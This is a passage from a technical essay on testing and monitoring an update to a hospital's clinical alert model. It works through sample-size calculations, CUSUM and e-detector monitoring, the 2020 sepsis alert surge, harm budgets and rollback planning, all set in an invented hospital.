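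In the invented hospital, each of the three groups of wards has about ten events a week, with a standard deviation of about three. A 10% rise is one more event a week, or roughly 0.3 standard deviations. The hospital could not detect this reliably even with 12 such groups. For a single participant, Bouwmeester and Jongerling estimate that power is close to zero unless the effect exceeds 1.5 standard deviations and there are more than 40 measurements.

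Slow effects are even harder to detect. With six participants, 60 measurements, three possible start points and an effect of 1 standard deviation, power was 97% when the effect appeared immediately. It fell to 40% when the effect built up over the first quarter of the treatment phase, and to 15% when it built up over half the phase. An autocorrelation of 0.5 reduced power less, to 80%. Bouwmeester and Jongerling therefore advise leaving out measurements taken while the effect is still building up.

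### Harms that never appear during the test

Some failures are so rare that the hospital hopes to see none at all, such as a software fault that silences every alert for a critically ill patient. If such a failure strikes each patient with probability p, the chance of seeing none in n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. This is the *rule of three*. After n patients without an event, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided n is above 30.

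To exclude a catastrophe rate of 1 in 10,000, the hospital needs 30,000 patients without a catastrophe, which takes 30 weeks with the candidate live. If one catastrophe occurs, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the hospital needs 47,000 patients to exclude the same rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule also applies to subgroups. If the cancer wards admit 100 patients a week, excluding the same rate among their patients takes almost six years.

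A small sample can miss a large increase in harm. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The upper limit on its reaction rate is 3/167, or 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients, so the new one could be 12 times as dangerous and still cause none in 167 patients.

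The rule assumes that somebody would have noticed the event. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a claim of zero harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, in how many patients and for how long. The rule also assumes that patients are independent. A fault that occurs only when the clocks change would have one or two chances to occur in 30 weeks, however many patients the hospital admitted.

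Finally, the rule suits only events that would not happen anyway. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of 1,250 patients given a painkiller. If none had developed liver problems, the upper limit on their rate would have been 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected a few cases even without the drug, so they added comparison groups. Some deaths on a hospital ward would also happen anyway, so a test that counts them needs a comparison group too.

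### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

Suppose the invented hospital runs each version for ten weeks and records 300 serious events with the incumbent and 315 with the candidate. The difference is 0.15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to +0.63. This difference is not statistically significant, but that does not show the update is safe, because the upper end of the interval would mean six more serious events every week, or more than 300 a year.

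The standard test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that the versions are equal. Data from a short or noisy test rarely contradict that assumption, so a careless evaluation is more likely than a thorough one to clear a harmful update. For example, Hornstra, Onghena and colleagues (2023) calculated in *Components of Behavioral Parent Training for Children With Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder* that six families would give 80% power to detect an added effect from a second set of parenting techniques. Graphs showed improvement in most of the children, but the randomization tests did not demonstrate an added effect. The second set may add nothing, or the study may have been too small to detect its effect.

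A test against a tolerance, which medical researchers call a *non-inferiority test*, reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the candidate is worse by at least ε and clears it only if the data contradict that. In practice, the whole 95% interval has to lie below ε, so more noise makes the candidate harder to approve. The ten-week result above would pass with a tolerance of 1 point and fail with one of 0.3.

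The number of patients per version, again for 80% power, is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (ε − true rise)².

The tolerance affects the result most. *The safety and efficacy of Houtou Jianweiling tablet* used this formula to plan a trial of a stomach medicine and arrived at only 99 patients per group, because the researchers would accept a success rate up to 15 percentage points lower.

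If the two versions are equally good, the hospital needs about 4,600 patients per version for a tolerance of 1 point, and 51,000 for a tolerance of 0.3 points. The first test takes less than five weeks on each version. But a tolerance of 1 point, which can sound strict for a model's error rate, would allow ten extra deaths or cardiac arrests a week on a base rate of 3%, and few hospitals would knowingly accept that.

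Clearing a better candidate takes fewer patients. If it lowers the event rate to 2.7%, the distance to a tolerance of 0.3 points doubles, and about 12,000 patients per version are enough. If the hospital will not have enough patients to test against the tolerance it can justify, the test cannot clear the update. Monitoring after the switch may still find the harm, but smaller harms take longer to find.

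### Getting more from the same weeks

The hospital could count a **more common outcome**, such as an urgent patient waiting more than 15 minutes. If the candidate raises this from 20% to 22% of admissions, the hospital needs only 6,500 patients per version to detect the change, or less than seven weeks on each. But this *intermediate outcome* may improve without benefiting patients, for instance because the team arrives sooner for patients who didn't need it. Hickey and colleagues mention combining several outcomes into one to get more events. However, a good alert may prevent deaths by sending more patients to intensive care, and an outcome that counts deaths and transfers together would then make the better version look worse.

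**Adjustment for patient risk.** Comparing patients with similar risk scores removes noise that comes from differences between patients, but only a little when events are rare. In the single-switch example, events occur in 11% of the 200 high-risk patients a week and 1% of the other 800. The old model's score explains only about 5.5% of the variance, so adjusting for it lowers the number of patients needed from 53,000 to about 50,000. Adjustment is still worthwhile because it protects against a change in the mix of patients.

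Restricting the test to high-risk patients would lengthen it from 53 weeks on each version to 66. Detecting a rise of one-tenth in their event rate takes fewer patients, only 13,250 per version, but the hospital admits just 200 such patients a week.

**Prior information.** The hospital could start from what it already believes about the update. For the contrast agent, Winkler and colleagues assume beforehand that the risk is probably like the old agent's 0.15%, and 95% likely to be below 0.75%. With that assumption, the upper limit after 167 patients without a reaction is 0.11% instead of 1.8%. Most of that reassurance comes from the assumption and very little from the patients. For a retrained model, similarity to the old one is what the test should examine. Past updates can supply better evidence, but a hospital may have had only three or four, while a ride-sharing platform can learn from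 a large collection of earlier experiments.

The hospital can shorten a live switchback by comparing outcomes only among the 50 patients a week on whom the two versions disagree. It can identify them by having the inactive version keep scoring patients silently. If 20% of these patients have an event with the incumbent and the candidate adds three events a week, their event rate rises to 26%. Detecting that increase takes about 770 patients per version, or 15 weeks on each instead of 53.

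This saves a lot of time, but it can miss serious harm to the other 950 patients. They get the same alert decision from both versions, so the comparison ignores them, but they share a response team with everyone else. If the candidate's extra alerts delay help for them, the comparison will not show it. The hospital should therefore also track how long all urgent patients wait, since these waits are common enough to measure.

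Disagreements also speed up a shadow run. If two versions are equally accurate and the tolerance is 1 point, a single planned analysis needs about 200 labeled disagreements, or four weeks' worth. Balachandran's protocol needed about 1,000, partly because it lets the operator check the results at any time.

**Pooling successive updates.** Saul and Norbury combined the results of 19 children with Stouffer's method, which converts each p-value to a z-score, adds the scores and divides by the square root of their number. A z-score of 1.0 is unconvincing for a single update (one-sided p = 0.16), but four such updates combine to 4/√4 = 2.0 (p = 0.02). This is good evidence about the hospital's retraining process but little evidence about the latest update, because three good updates can outweigh a bad fourth in the combined score. Pooling the same update across several hospitals avoids that problem,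 although each hospital has its own staff and response team.

### What each design can detect

The table gives the smallest rise in serious events per 1,000 admissions that each design would detect with 80% power in the invented hospital, where the usual number is 30. The calculation assumes a two-sided 5% test, one planned analysis, a weekly variance of 29 and an autocorrelation of 0.3. For most rows, the formula is

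2.8 × √(2 × 29 × F / h),

where h is the number of usable weeks on each version and F is the variance inflation. The remaining assumptions are:

- The weekly designs have no carryover. The reversal design loses the first week of each phase, and its F is 1.86.
- Among the 50 patients on whom the versions disagree, 20% have an event with the incumbent, so the weekly variance is 8.
- The small-step row shows how large the full update's effect would have to be if the hospital tested only a tenth of it and the effect grew in proportion.
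- The staggered design compares three equal groups of wards within the same week, which multiplies the variance by a further 3.6. It cannot detect harm that all wards share.
- The single switch has two years of earlier records, and the months count from the switch. Fitting a trend on each side makes the variance four times as large. The figure is for an immediate jump, with nothing else changing on that date.
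- The shadow run counts extra mistakes instead of events and assumes that the incumbent's alerts do not bias the labels.
- The last row uses the rule of three, with the candidate live for half of the time.

The three-month figures are optimistic, because the variance grows with the event rate and so few weeks leave little room for a randomization test.

| Design | 3 months | 12 months | 24 months |
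|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run, all disagreements labeled (extra mistakes) | 5.5 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Random order within each pair of weeks | 7.0 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Coin flip every week | 8.4 | 4.2 | 3.0 |
| Coin flip every week, disagreements only | 4.4 | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Coin flip every week, one-tenth step | 84 | 42 | 30 |
| Reversal design with four phases | 14 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| Staggered start in three groups of wards | 22 | 11 | 7.7 |
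| Single switch | 12 | 7.0 | 5.7 |
| Catastrophe rate excluded if none occurs | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 8,700 | 1 in 17,000 |

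## Monitoring for harm after the update

In the invented hospital, a year of weekly coin flips can reliably detect a rise of about four serious events per 1,000 admissions. The test can miss smaller harms, and some harms begin only after it ends. Once the hospital adopts the candidate for everyone, it has no second live version for comparison, so it has to keep checking whether outcomes have got worse.

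### A running sum that cannot fall below zero

The standard tool for monitoring for harm after an update is the CUSUM ("cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954. It scores each observation by the logarithm of how many times more likely that observation would be after a specified change than before it (Wang and Xie, 2022, *Sequential change-point detection*).

Suppose the hospital wants to know if its event rate has risen from 3% to 4.5%. A patient with an event scores ln(0.045/0.03), or +0.405. A patient without one scores ln(0.955/0.97), or −0.0156, so it takes 26 uneventful admissions to cancel one event. After each patient,

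new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + score),

and the alarm sounds when the sum passes a limit, b. The hospital needs to store only the current sum.

Here are five invented weeks of 1,000 admissions each, with a limit of 5. The scores are added up weekly to keep the table short:

| Week | Events | Week's score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | −3.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 34 | −1.3 | 0.4 |
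| 4 | 45 | +3.4 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 46 | +3.8 | 7.6 (alarm) |

Without the reset at zero, the good first week would have left the sum at −3.8. The sum would then have reached only 3.8 by the end of week 5, too low to trigger the alarm.

### The price of fewer false alarms

A monitor that runs indefinitely will eventually raise a false alarm, so a 5% error rate is of little use for describing it. Statisticians instead use the *average run length*, the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the limit b increases the average run length but also delays detection of a real change.

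Two short arguments link these quantities. When nothing has changed, a sum that starts at zero has a probability of at most e^(−b) of reaching b before it falls back to zero. On average it therefore needs at least e^b attempts, and the average run length is at least e^b. After the change, the sum rises by an average of I per patient, where

I = p₁ × ln(p₁/p₀) + (1 − p₁) × ln[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)]

is the information in one observation, p₀ is the old rate and p₁ the new one. Climbing to b takes about b/I patients. Putting the two together gives the first-order result:

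delay ≈ ln(average run length) / I.

Wang and Xie show that, for very long average run lengths, no other method can do better than this.

If the hospital accepts one false alarm per 52,000 patients, or one a year, the logarithm of 52,000 is 10.86. For a rise from 3% to 4.5%, I is 0.00336 and the delay is about 3,200 patients, during which about 48 extra adverse events occur. If the rate doubles to 6%, I is 0.0121, the delay is about 900 patients, and 27 extra events occur.

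These delays are too pessimistic for a hospital, because e^b is only a lower bound on the average run length and often a very loose one. Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, give an example from surgery with a limit of 2.9. The bound promises an average run of 18 patients, while their simulations gave about 1,300. In the invented hospital, a limit of 10.86 would produce a false alarm less than once in 300 years. A limit of about 5 is enough for one a year. Treating the sum as a smooth random walk gives these closer figures:

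| Change in event rate | First-order delay | Extra events | Delay with a limit fitted to one false alarm a year | Extra events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% to 4.5% | 3,200 patients | 48 | 1,200 patients | 18 |
| 3% to 6% | 900 patients | 27 | 430 patients | 13 |

The delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms, so halving their frequency adds only ln 2 / I to the delay. For the smaller rise, that is about 200 patients and three extra events.

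The fitted limit is based on the assumption that patients are independent, but hospital patients are not. If outbreaks and staff shortages make the variance of the weekly count 1.7 times as large, a chart with the same limit would raise a false alarm roughly every ten weeks. The hospital should therefore fit the limit by simulating from its past records, including those from outbreaks. It can also predict each week's count from the season and chart the difference between the actual and predicted counts, as Feng and colleagues suggest in their paper on hospital quality improvement.

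### Adjusting for how ill the patients are

An ordinary CUSUM can signal an alarm when patients are sicker, even if care is no worse. In the single-switch example, the incumbent's silent scores marked 200 of the 1,000 weekly admissions as high-risk, with an event rate of 11% against 1% for the rest. If a nearby hospital closes a ward and 350 of the 1,000 are now high-risk, the overall rate will rise from 3% to 4.5% although the rate within each group is unchanged.

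Surgeons have the same problem, since some of them take on harder operations than others. Steiner and colleagues introduced a risk-adjusted CUSUM for surgery in 2000. For a patient whose expected probability of death is p, the score is

- ln[R / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient dies
- ln[1 / (1 − p + Rp)] if the patient survives.

R is the increase in the odds of death that the chart is designed to detect, and it is commonly set to 2, meaning a doubling. If the invented hospital's chart tracked serious events instead of deaths, an event in a high-risk patient would add 0.59 and an event in a low-risk patient would add 0.68. An uneventful high-risk admission would subtract 0.10, ten times as much as an uneventful low-risk one. The influx of sicker patients would then not shift the chart.

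Many surgical teams use a simpler chart that adds up expected deaths minus observed deaths, with no reset. Steiner and Woodall compared it with the risk-adjusted CUSUM by simulation. When six patients in a row died in a series with a 10% death rate, every CUSUM chart was beyond its limit at the next patient, but only 32% of the simpler charts were. The simpler chart can build up a surplus during good periods, which later excess deaths can take a long time to cancel. Both charts were slow to detect a small change. A hundred patients after the death rate rose from 10% to 12.5%, 12% of the CUSUM charts and 7% of the simpler ones were beyond their limits.

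The simpler chart is easier to read, though, because its height is a number of patients. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* (Cordier, Prieur and colleagues, 2024) combines it with a CUSUM and tries the combination on 45 surgeons in Lyon. The CUSUM runs in the background, and when it signals, the software colors the stretch since the sum was last at zero and counts the excess events in it. In the five-week example, that stretch is weeks 2 to 5, which had 166 events when 120 were expected. The excess of 46 probably overstates the harm, because the software selects the stretch for its bad results.

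The expected risks must come from a source other than the candidate, and the incumbent's silent scores at admission are a safer source. If the candidate supplied the expected risks and overestimated everyone's risk, the chart's expected event count would be too high and real harm would look normal.

### Alarms that do not need a full model of the data

A CUSUM needs a probability for every outcome before and after the change. These probabilities are easy to specify for an event that either happens or doesn't, but harder for waiting times, whose distribution may have no convenient formula. E-detectors (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2023) control the average run length without such a formula.

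They build on *e-processes*. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) describes an e-process as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the gambler's expected wealth is never more than 1, no matter when the gambler stops, so large winnings are evidence against the claim.

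Nobody knows when a change will begin, so an e-detector starts a new gambler with 1 unit at every observation and adds up all their wealth. If nothing has changed, the expected total when monitoring stops is at most the expected number of observations. If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 52,000, the expected total at the alarm is at least 52,000, so the expected number of observations until a false alarm is also at least 52,000. This guarantee is exact, and the hospital doesn't need a simulation to get it.

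In the invented hospital, each gambler's wealth could be multiplied after every patient by

1 + λ × (x − 0.03),

where x is 1 for an event and 0 otherwise. With λ at 0.515, an event multiplies the wealth by 1.5 and an uneventful admission multiplies it by 0.985. The logarithms of these factors are exactly the CUSUM scores from before. By the same kind of approximation, the detector would find a rise to 4.5% after about 1,400 patients, slightly later than a CUSUM with a well-fitted limit. The same formula works for any outcome with a known range, such as a waiting time capped at an hour. The hospital would divide the wait by 60 minutes and replace 0.03 with the acceptable average.

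Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the Cleveland Cavaliers basketball team. They tracked the points difference in every game from the 2010–11 season onward, assuming only that no game would be won or lost by more than 80 points. The detector was set to detect a change from an average of −1 or lower to an average above +1, and to run for at least 1,000 games on average before a false alarm. It raised an alarm during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had returned to the team.

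The method still requires a definition of normal. In the hospital, the guarantee holds if every patient's chance of an event, given everything that has happened so far, is at most 3%. Patients' outcomes need not be independent, but an outbreak that pushes the rate to 4% for three weeks counts as a real change, and the alarm may well sound. The hospital could define normal as anything up to 3.5%, but each patient would then provide about 60% less information about a rise to 4.5%, so detection would take much longer.

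Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, present a method that doesn't require specifying in advance which values are normal and which are not. For every possible unchanging distribution, the method keeps a running score of the evidence against it. It raises an alarm when even the lowest score reaches a threshold, which means that no single unchanging distribution explains the data well. The method can detect a change in either direction, and it limits early false alarms. With the threshold at 52,000, the chance of a false alarm in the first 10,000 patients is at most 10,000/52,000, or 19%. The main results assume independent observations, although the paper includes a version for one simple kind of dependence.

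### When the predictions alter the treatment

All these charts can monitor patients' outcomes. A hospital may also want to monitor whether the model's predictions are still accurate, but the bias that affects shadow comparisons applies here too, because treatment can prevent the event that the model predicted.

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) studies this with a hypothetical model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. After seeing the prediction, a clinician either books a follow-up appointment or discharges the patient without one.

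They compare three criteria, each of which refers to what would happen under a given treatment:

1. On average, enough of the patients predicted to return do return, and enough of those predicted to stay out do stay out.
2. The same holds within each of several groups of patients named in advance.
3. In no group are the predicted risks more extreme than the true risks by more than a set margin.

Each criterion can use data from ordinary care, where clinicians choose the treatment, or from care where treatment is randomized with known probabilities. This gives six procedures, all variants of the CUSUM.

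The first two criteria correct for treatment by dividing each outcome by the probability that the patient would receive the treatment they got. This fails if some patients are certain to get one treatment, which becomes more likely as the model gets more accurate and clinicians follow it more closely. With data from ordinary care, the hospital also needs time to learn how clinicians choose treatments before it can start monitoring. The third criterion avoids both problems because it compares each prediction directly with the outcome under the treatment given. With data from ordinary care, it still assumes that the records contain every factor that affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome.

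In the simulations, the risk of readmission changed suddenly at patient 500. The 12 scenarios differed in which treatment and which patients were affected, and in whether the change was 10 or 20 percentage points. Each procedure had a 10% chance of a false alarm over 4,000 patients. The third criterion was consistently the most powerful of those that corrected for treatment, and its advantage tended to be larger when the change was smaller or affected fewer patients.

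A naive chart that ignored treatment was the fastest to detect a change that affected everyone, partly because the model's apparent accuracy had already dropped when clinicians started using it. In other scenarios it was among the slowest.

Randomizing treatment had mixed effects on detection speed. It sped up detection when the change affected patients with a follow-up appointment, but slowed it when the change affected patients without one, because ordinary care already supplied more data on patients without an appointment. Randomizing made little difference for the third criterion, so a hospital that cannot randomize patients loses little by using that criterion with ordinary data. Feng and colleagues consider this a reasonable choice for this model.

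The simulation favored that choice, however, because its clinicians based their decisions only on the model's predictions, so there were no hidden reasons for treatment. The third criterion can also trigger an alarm for a model that was badly calibrated from the start and has not changed. It also needs a model that predicts each patient's risk both with and without treatment, whereas many alert systems produce a single score. Even a perfect version would show only that the predictions had become less accurate, not whether anyone had been harmed.

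### The sepsis alerts that doubled

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused alerts from the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used commercial system that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Later accounts tend to leave out details. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues, 2024) says that a sepsis model's alert rate more than doubled during the pandemic and that the hospital had to shut the service down as a result.

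The primary report on the number of alerts, *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021), is more complicated. Michigan paused the alerts because nurses reported too many of them. The doubling comes from a later count across 24 hospitals in four health systems, of which Michigan was one:

| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
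|---|---|---|
| Patients in the hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

The share of patients with an alert more than doubled, but the number of alerts rose by only 43% because the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Wong and colleagues explain that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. The cancellations alone could raise the share of patients with an alert but not the total number of alerts, which suggests that the new patients were triggering many alerts.

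These figures don't show whether the model had become less accurate, and Wong and colleagues did not evaluate its accuracy. Very ill patients may have needed every one of those alerts. The nurses still had good reason to complain, since even accurate alerts can overwhelm an understaffed ward. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues, however, found no surge in alerts during the pandemic when they tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury on records from two German hospitals.

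The number of alerts is still worth charting because it is available immediately and can show that a team is overloaded. It should have its own chart because it can fall without the alerts becoming more useful. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would have substantially reduced the number of alerts, but the proportion that were correct would still have been low.

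### Was it the update?

The alerts in those 24 hospitals rose because of a pandemic. If Michigan had installed a new version of the model that March, a monitor would have sounded the same alarm, and staff would have blamed the new version. A CUSUM detects a change and roughly when it happened, but identifying the cause requires separate evidence.

If the candidate's alerts double, the quickest check is to compare them with the alerts from the incumbent, which is still running silently. If the incumbent's alerts have doubled too, the patients or the incoming data have probably changed. If only the candidate's have doubled, the two versions must be handling something differently, such as a laboratory test that now arrives under a new code. The check is imperfect because the candidate's alerts change treatment, which changes the later data that both versions receive.

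Charts of the model's inputs can narrow the search further, and staff can check them before outcomes are known. In the quality-improvement paper, Feng and colleagues distinguish a change in the patients, such as a wave of older patients, from a change in the relationship between patients' data and their outcomes, as when a new treatment makes low blood pressure less dangerous. The second kind is more likely to mean that the model needs work. They recommend drawing a diagram of possible causes, grouped by type, and keeping up with announced changes in hospital policy. A dated log of such changes is most useful if staff write it before any alarm, when nobody is looking for something to blame.

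They also warn against reading too much into charts of which variables the model relies on most. A variable's importance to the model may rise only because more patients now have extreme values of it, even if it has become less useful for predicting the outcome.

An alarm about a rise in serious events is harder to explain than one about a rise in alerts, because running the old model silently doesn't reveal what would have happened to patients had it stayed in use. To estimate how much of the rise the update caused, the hospital needs the methods for evaluating a single switch, such as a comparison with another hospital. It may have to act before it has that estimate, because a harmful update would keep harming patients during the investigation.

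### Outcomes that arrive late

The delays given so far apply only if the hospital learns each patient's outcome immediately. If it counts events within 30 days of admission, the chart always runs about 4,300 patients behind. A rise to 4.5% would then take about 5,500 patients to detect instead of 1,200, with 82 extra events instead of 18. Most of that delay comes from waiting for outcomes, so a better chart would shorten it only a little.

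Feng and colleagues suggest monitoring an earlier outcome as well, for example how well a model of 30-day survival predicts survival to day five. They argue that this substitute need not meet the strict standards for judging a treatment, because a false alarm does much less harm than approving a bad drug.

The same idea works for event rates. Suppose 60% of the hospital's 30-day events happen in the first five days. The early rate would rise from 1.8% to 2.7%. With fewer events to count, the chart would need data from about 1,800 patients to detect the increase, but the data would lag by only 700 patients. The hospital would therefore detect the harm after 2,500 patients and 38 extra events, less than half the number of extra events it would have if it waited for 30-day outcomes. It should keep the 30-day chart too, because the five-day chart would show an improvement even if the update merely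 postponed deaths from the fourth day to the tenth.

Late outcomes can also distort a chart if good and bad outcomes take different amounts of time to confirm. Staff may record a death the same day, but can't confirm 30-day survival until day 30. A chart that adds each patient as soon as the outcome is known will include deaths before survivors and raise a false alarm. One that counts everyone without a recorded death as a survivor will make recent weeks look too safe. The hospital can avoid both errors by entering every patient at the same interval after admission.

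### Which baseline to use

Every chart compares new results with a baseline. After an update, the hospital could use either the incumbent's record or the candidate's first few months. Comparing with the incumbent's record shows whether results are worse than before the update, while comparing with the candidate's first few months shows whether the candidate's own results have worsened over time.

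The right baseline for detecting immediate harm from the update is the previous model's record, excluding any bad stretch that prompted the retraining. As with any before-and-after comparison, other changes that happened around the same time could cause or hide a difference.

The candidate's own first months give a more up-to-date baseline, but they already contain any immediate harm. Suppose the update raises the event rate to 4.5% on its first day, and the hospital sets its baseline from the next three months. The baseline will then be 4.5%, and the chart will not signal the increase. More sophisticated statistics cannot solve this, because, as Saha and Ramdas point out, a change at the very start is indistinguishable from no change when the distribution before the change is unknown. The hospital can run both charts, using the one with the older baseline to look for immediate harm and the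 one with the newer baseline to look for later deterioration.

The baseline is also an estimate, and small errors in it can make false alarms more frequent. A 3% rate estimated from ten weeks of records has a standard error of about 0.17 percentage points. If the hospital assumes 3% but the true rate has been 3.2% all along, false alarms will come about every 20 weeks instead of once a year.

This limits how useful monitoring is for small harms. In theory, a chart tuned to a rise from 3% to 3.3% would detect it in about ten weeks, while comparing two versions would take a year on each. The chart seems faster partly because its design allows more false alarms, but mostly because it rests on the assumptions that the old rate is known and that only the update could have changed it. However, an ordinary winter can easily change the rate by more than 0.3 points.

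### Harm that the monitor comes to accept

To account for winter and other changes, a hospital may use a moving baseline, for example by always comparing the latest results with the previous 13 weeks. This prevents many false alarms, but it can hide harm that develops slowly.

Suppose nurses gradually lose trust in the candidate's alerts, and the event rate climbs steadily from 3% to 4.5% over two years. The chart with the moving baseline compares the current rate with data that are on average about seven weeks old, and in seven weeks the rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. That chart would sound an alarm every seven or eight months, not much more often than if nothing were wrong, and there would be about 780 extra events over the two years. A chart with a fixed baseline of 3% would probably sound an alarm within six months, after about 50 extra events.

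Routine maintenance can hide harm in the same way a moving baseline does. If the hospital refits its risk adjustment to recent patients every year, the expected number of events rises along with the harm. If staff restart the chart after an alarm they can't explain and set the new baseline from recent weeks, they unintentionally accept the higher rate as normal.

The standard can also slip over repeated updates. If each version raises the event rate by 0.1 percentage points, each increase may be within the tolerance, and a monitor that restarts with each update will probably miss the trend. After five updates the rate will have risen from 3.0% to 3.5%, or five extra events a week.

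The remedy is to keep at least one chart with a fixed baseline, and to require a named person to approve any change to it. The hospital can still adapt the model itself. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) tested software that makes a decision by itself only when its confidence is above a threshold, with a fixed accuracy target for those decisions. When changing data made the software less accurate, it met the target more often if the threshold was rechecked and adjusted in every period. A hospital can likewise adjust its alerts as patients change while holding the acceptable rate of harm fixed.

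## Limiting harm and deciding whether to keep the update

The hospital should write down and date its rules for withdrawing the update before the switch. Otherwise, when an alarm sounds, the staff on duty will have to make up the rules after seeing the results, and the people who argued for the update will have a reason to ask for one more week.

### The plan to write before the switch

Suppose the invented hospital plans a 12-week test. In every pair of weeks each version runs for one week, in random order. Its plan could look like this:

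| Decision | The invented hospital's rule |
|---|---|
| Primary outcome | Average wait of patients in urgent need |
| Tolerance | 2 extra minutes |
| Maximum exposure | Six weeks with the candidate live |
| Stopping limits | An alarm on the chart of serious events, or one case in which the software failed to deliver an alert |
| Who may revert | The duty physician or the duty engineer, at any hour, without a meeting |
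| Enough evidence to keep the candidate | The whole 95% interval for the extra wait is below 2 minutes, and the test has reached no stopping limit |
| If the evidence is unclear | The incumbent stays, unless its own results have fallen below a minimum that the hospital set beforehand |

A short test will often need the last row, which is easy to forget. In the earlier 24-week example, the average wait varied by about 1.4 minutes from week to week within a phase. With that much variation, this plan would almost always clear a candidate that shortened waits by 2 minutes, but it would clear one that only matched the current model about half the time.

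Reverting to the incumbent model should require less authority than continuing with the update, because a mistaken reversion usually just causes a delay, while a mistaken decision to continue can injure people. Feng and colleagues, in their paper on hospital quality improvement, recommend that a team from several departments look after a hospital's models. They also point out that a vendor monitoring its own product has a conflict of interest. For the same reason, the vendor should not be the only party able to switch off the update. Whoever reverts early should record the time and the reason, since the analyst needs both to judge how much the interruption has biased the comparison.

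### From a harm budget to a test length

The six-week limit comes from a *harm budget*, the number of extra adverse events that the hospital is prepared to risk in order to learn whether the candidate is better. If the candidate causes d extra events per patient, then

maximum number of patients = harm budget / d.

The hospital doesn't know d before the test, but it can use the shadow run to choose a pessimistic but credible value. In the invented hospital, the incumbent alone flags 25 patients a week. Without treatment, 40% of them would have a serious event, and treatment prevents half of those events. In the worst case, the candidate drops these alerts and the 25 alerts that it alone raises do no good. There would then be 25 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 5 extra events a week, and the event rate would rise from 3% to 3.5%. If the hospital allows up to 30 extra events, the candidate can be live for 30/5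 = 6 weeks. This ignores any harm to other patients from a heavier workload, so the hospital might reasonably choose a shorter limit.

Clinicians and patients' representatives should set the budget, and the analyst should then tell them what it can buy. The next table compares the time that 30 extra events allow with the time that a conventional test of the event rate needs for 80% power:

| Event rate with the candidate | Extra events per week | Weeks live within the budget | Weeks live to detect the rise | Extra events by then |
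|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3 | 10 | 53 | 160 |
| 3.5% | 5 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| 4% | 10 | 3 | 5 | 53 |
| 5% | 20 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 30 |

The hospital can run only the test in the last row, which would not reliably detect a smaller rise in serious events. The plan therefore uses waiting times as its primary outcome and keeps serious events as a reason to stop.

The budget limits the expected number of extra events, but the actual number may be higher. The hospital can't count the extra events directly, because nobody can tell which patients would have avoided an event under the incumbent. Six weeks at the old rate would bring about 180 events, give or take 13. If the candidate caused 30 more, the total would still fall short of 210 about half the time. Limiting how long the candidate is live protects patients even when nobody notices the harm, so the hospital shouldn't extend the test just because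 the count looks normal.

### Why the budget does not cover a catastrophe

The expected loss from a disaster can be small, however bad the disaster would be, if it is unlikely enough. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a software fault will silence every alert for a night during the test, and that 20 patients would die if it did. The expected loss is 0.2 deaths, which is small compared with a budget of 30 events.

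*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deploying language models, adds up the costs of failures that have a defensible price, such as a mistaken refund. It excludes severe clinical errors and similar failures from that total and sets a separate maximum probability for them. No gain elsewhere can compensate for exceeding that limit.

Setting a maximum rate of catastrophes is easier than showing that the system meets it. By the rule of three, seeing no catastrophe in 6,000 patients excludes only rates above 1 in 2,000, so the hospital has to rely mainly on engineering. A separate program could page the duty engineer if the system has raised no alerts for several hours, and nurses could keep a simple rule, based on blood pressure and breathing rate, that works without the model. In a plant, a mechanical relief valve likewise works whichever controller is running. Rolling out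 the update in small steps also limits how many people a fault can affect at once.

### What rollback can undo

Rollback, which means restoring the previous version, stops new harm from the candidate if the old version still works, but it does not help patients the candidate has already harmed.

By the time of a rollback, the old version may no longer fit the hospital's data, as with a planned return in a reversal design. Staff may also have lost the habit of checking a warning sign that the old version never covered. The hospital should therefore test the switch back before the experiment and repeat the test periodically while the candidate is live, measuring the time from the decision to roll back to the first correct alert. If five extra events occur each week under the candidate, a rollback that takes a week instead of an hour allows about five more of them.

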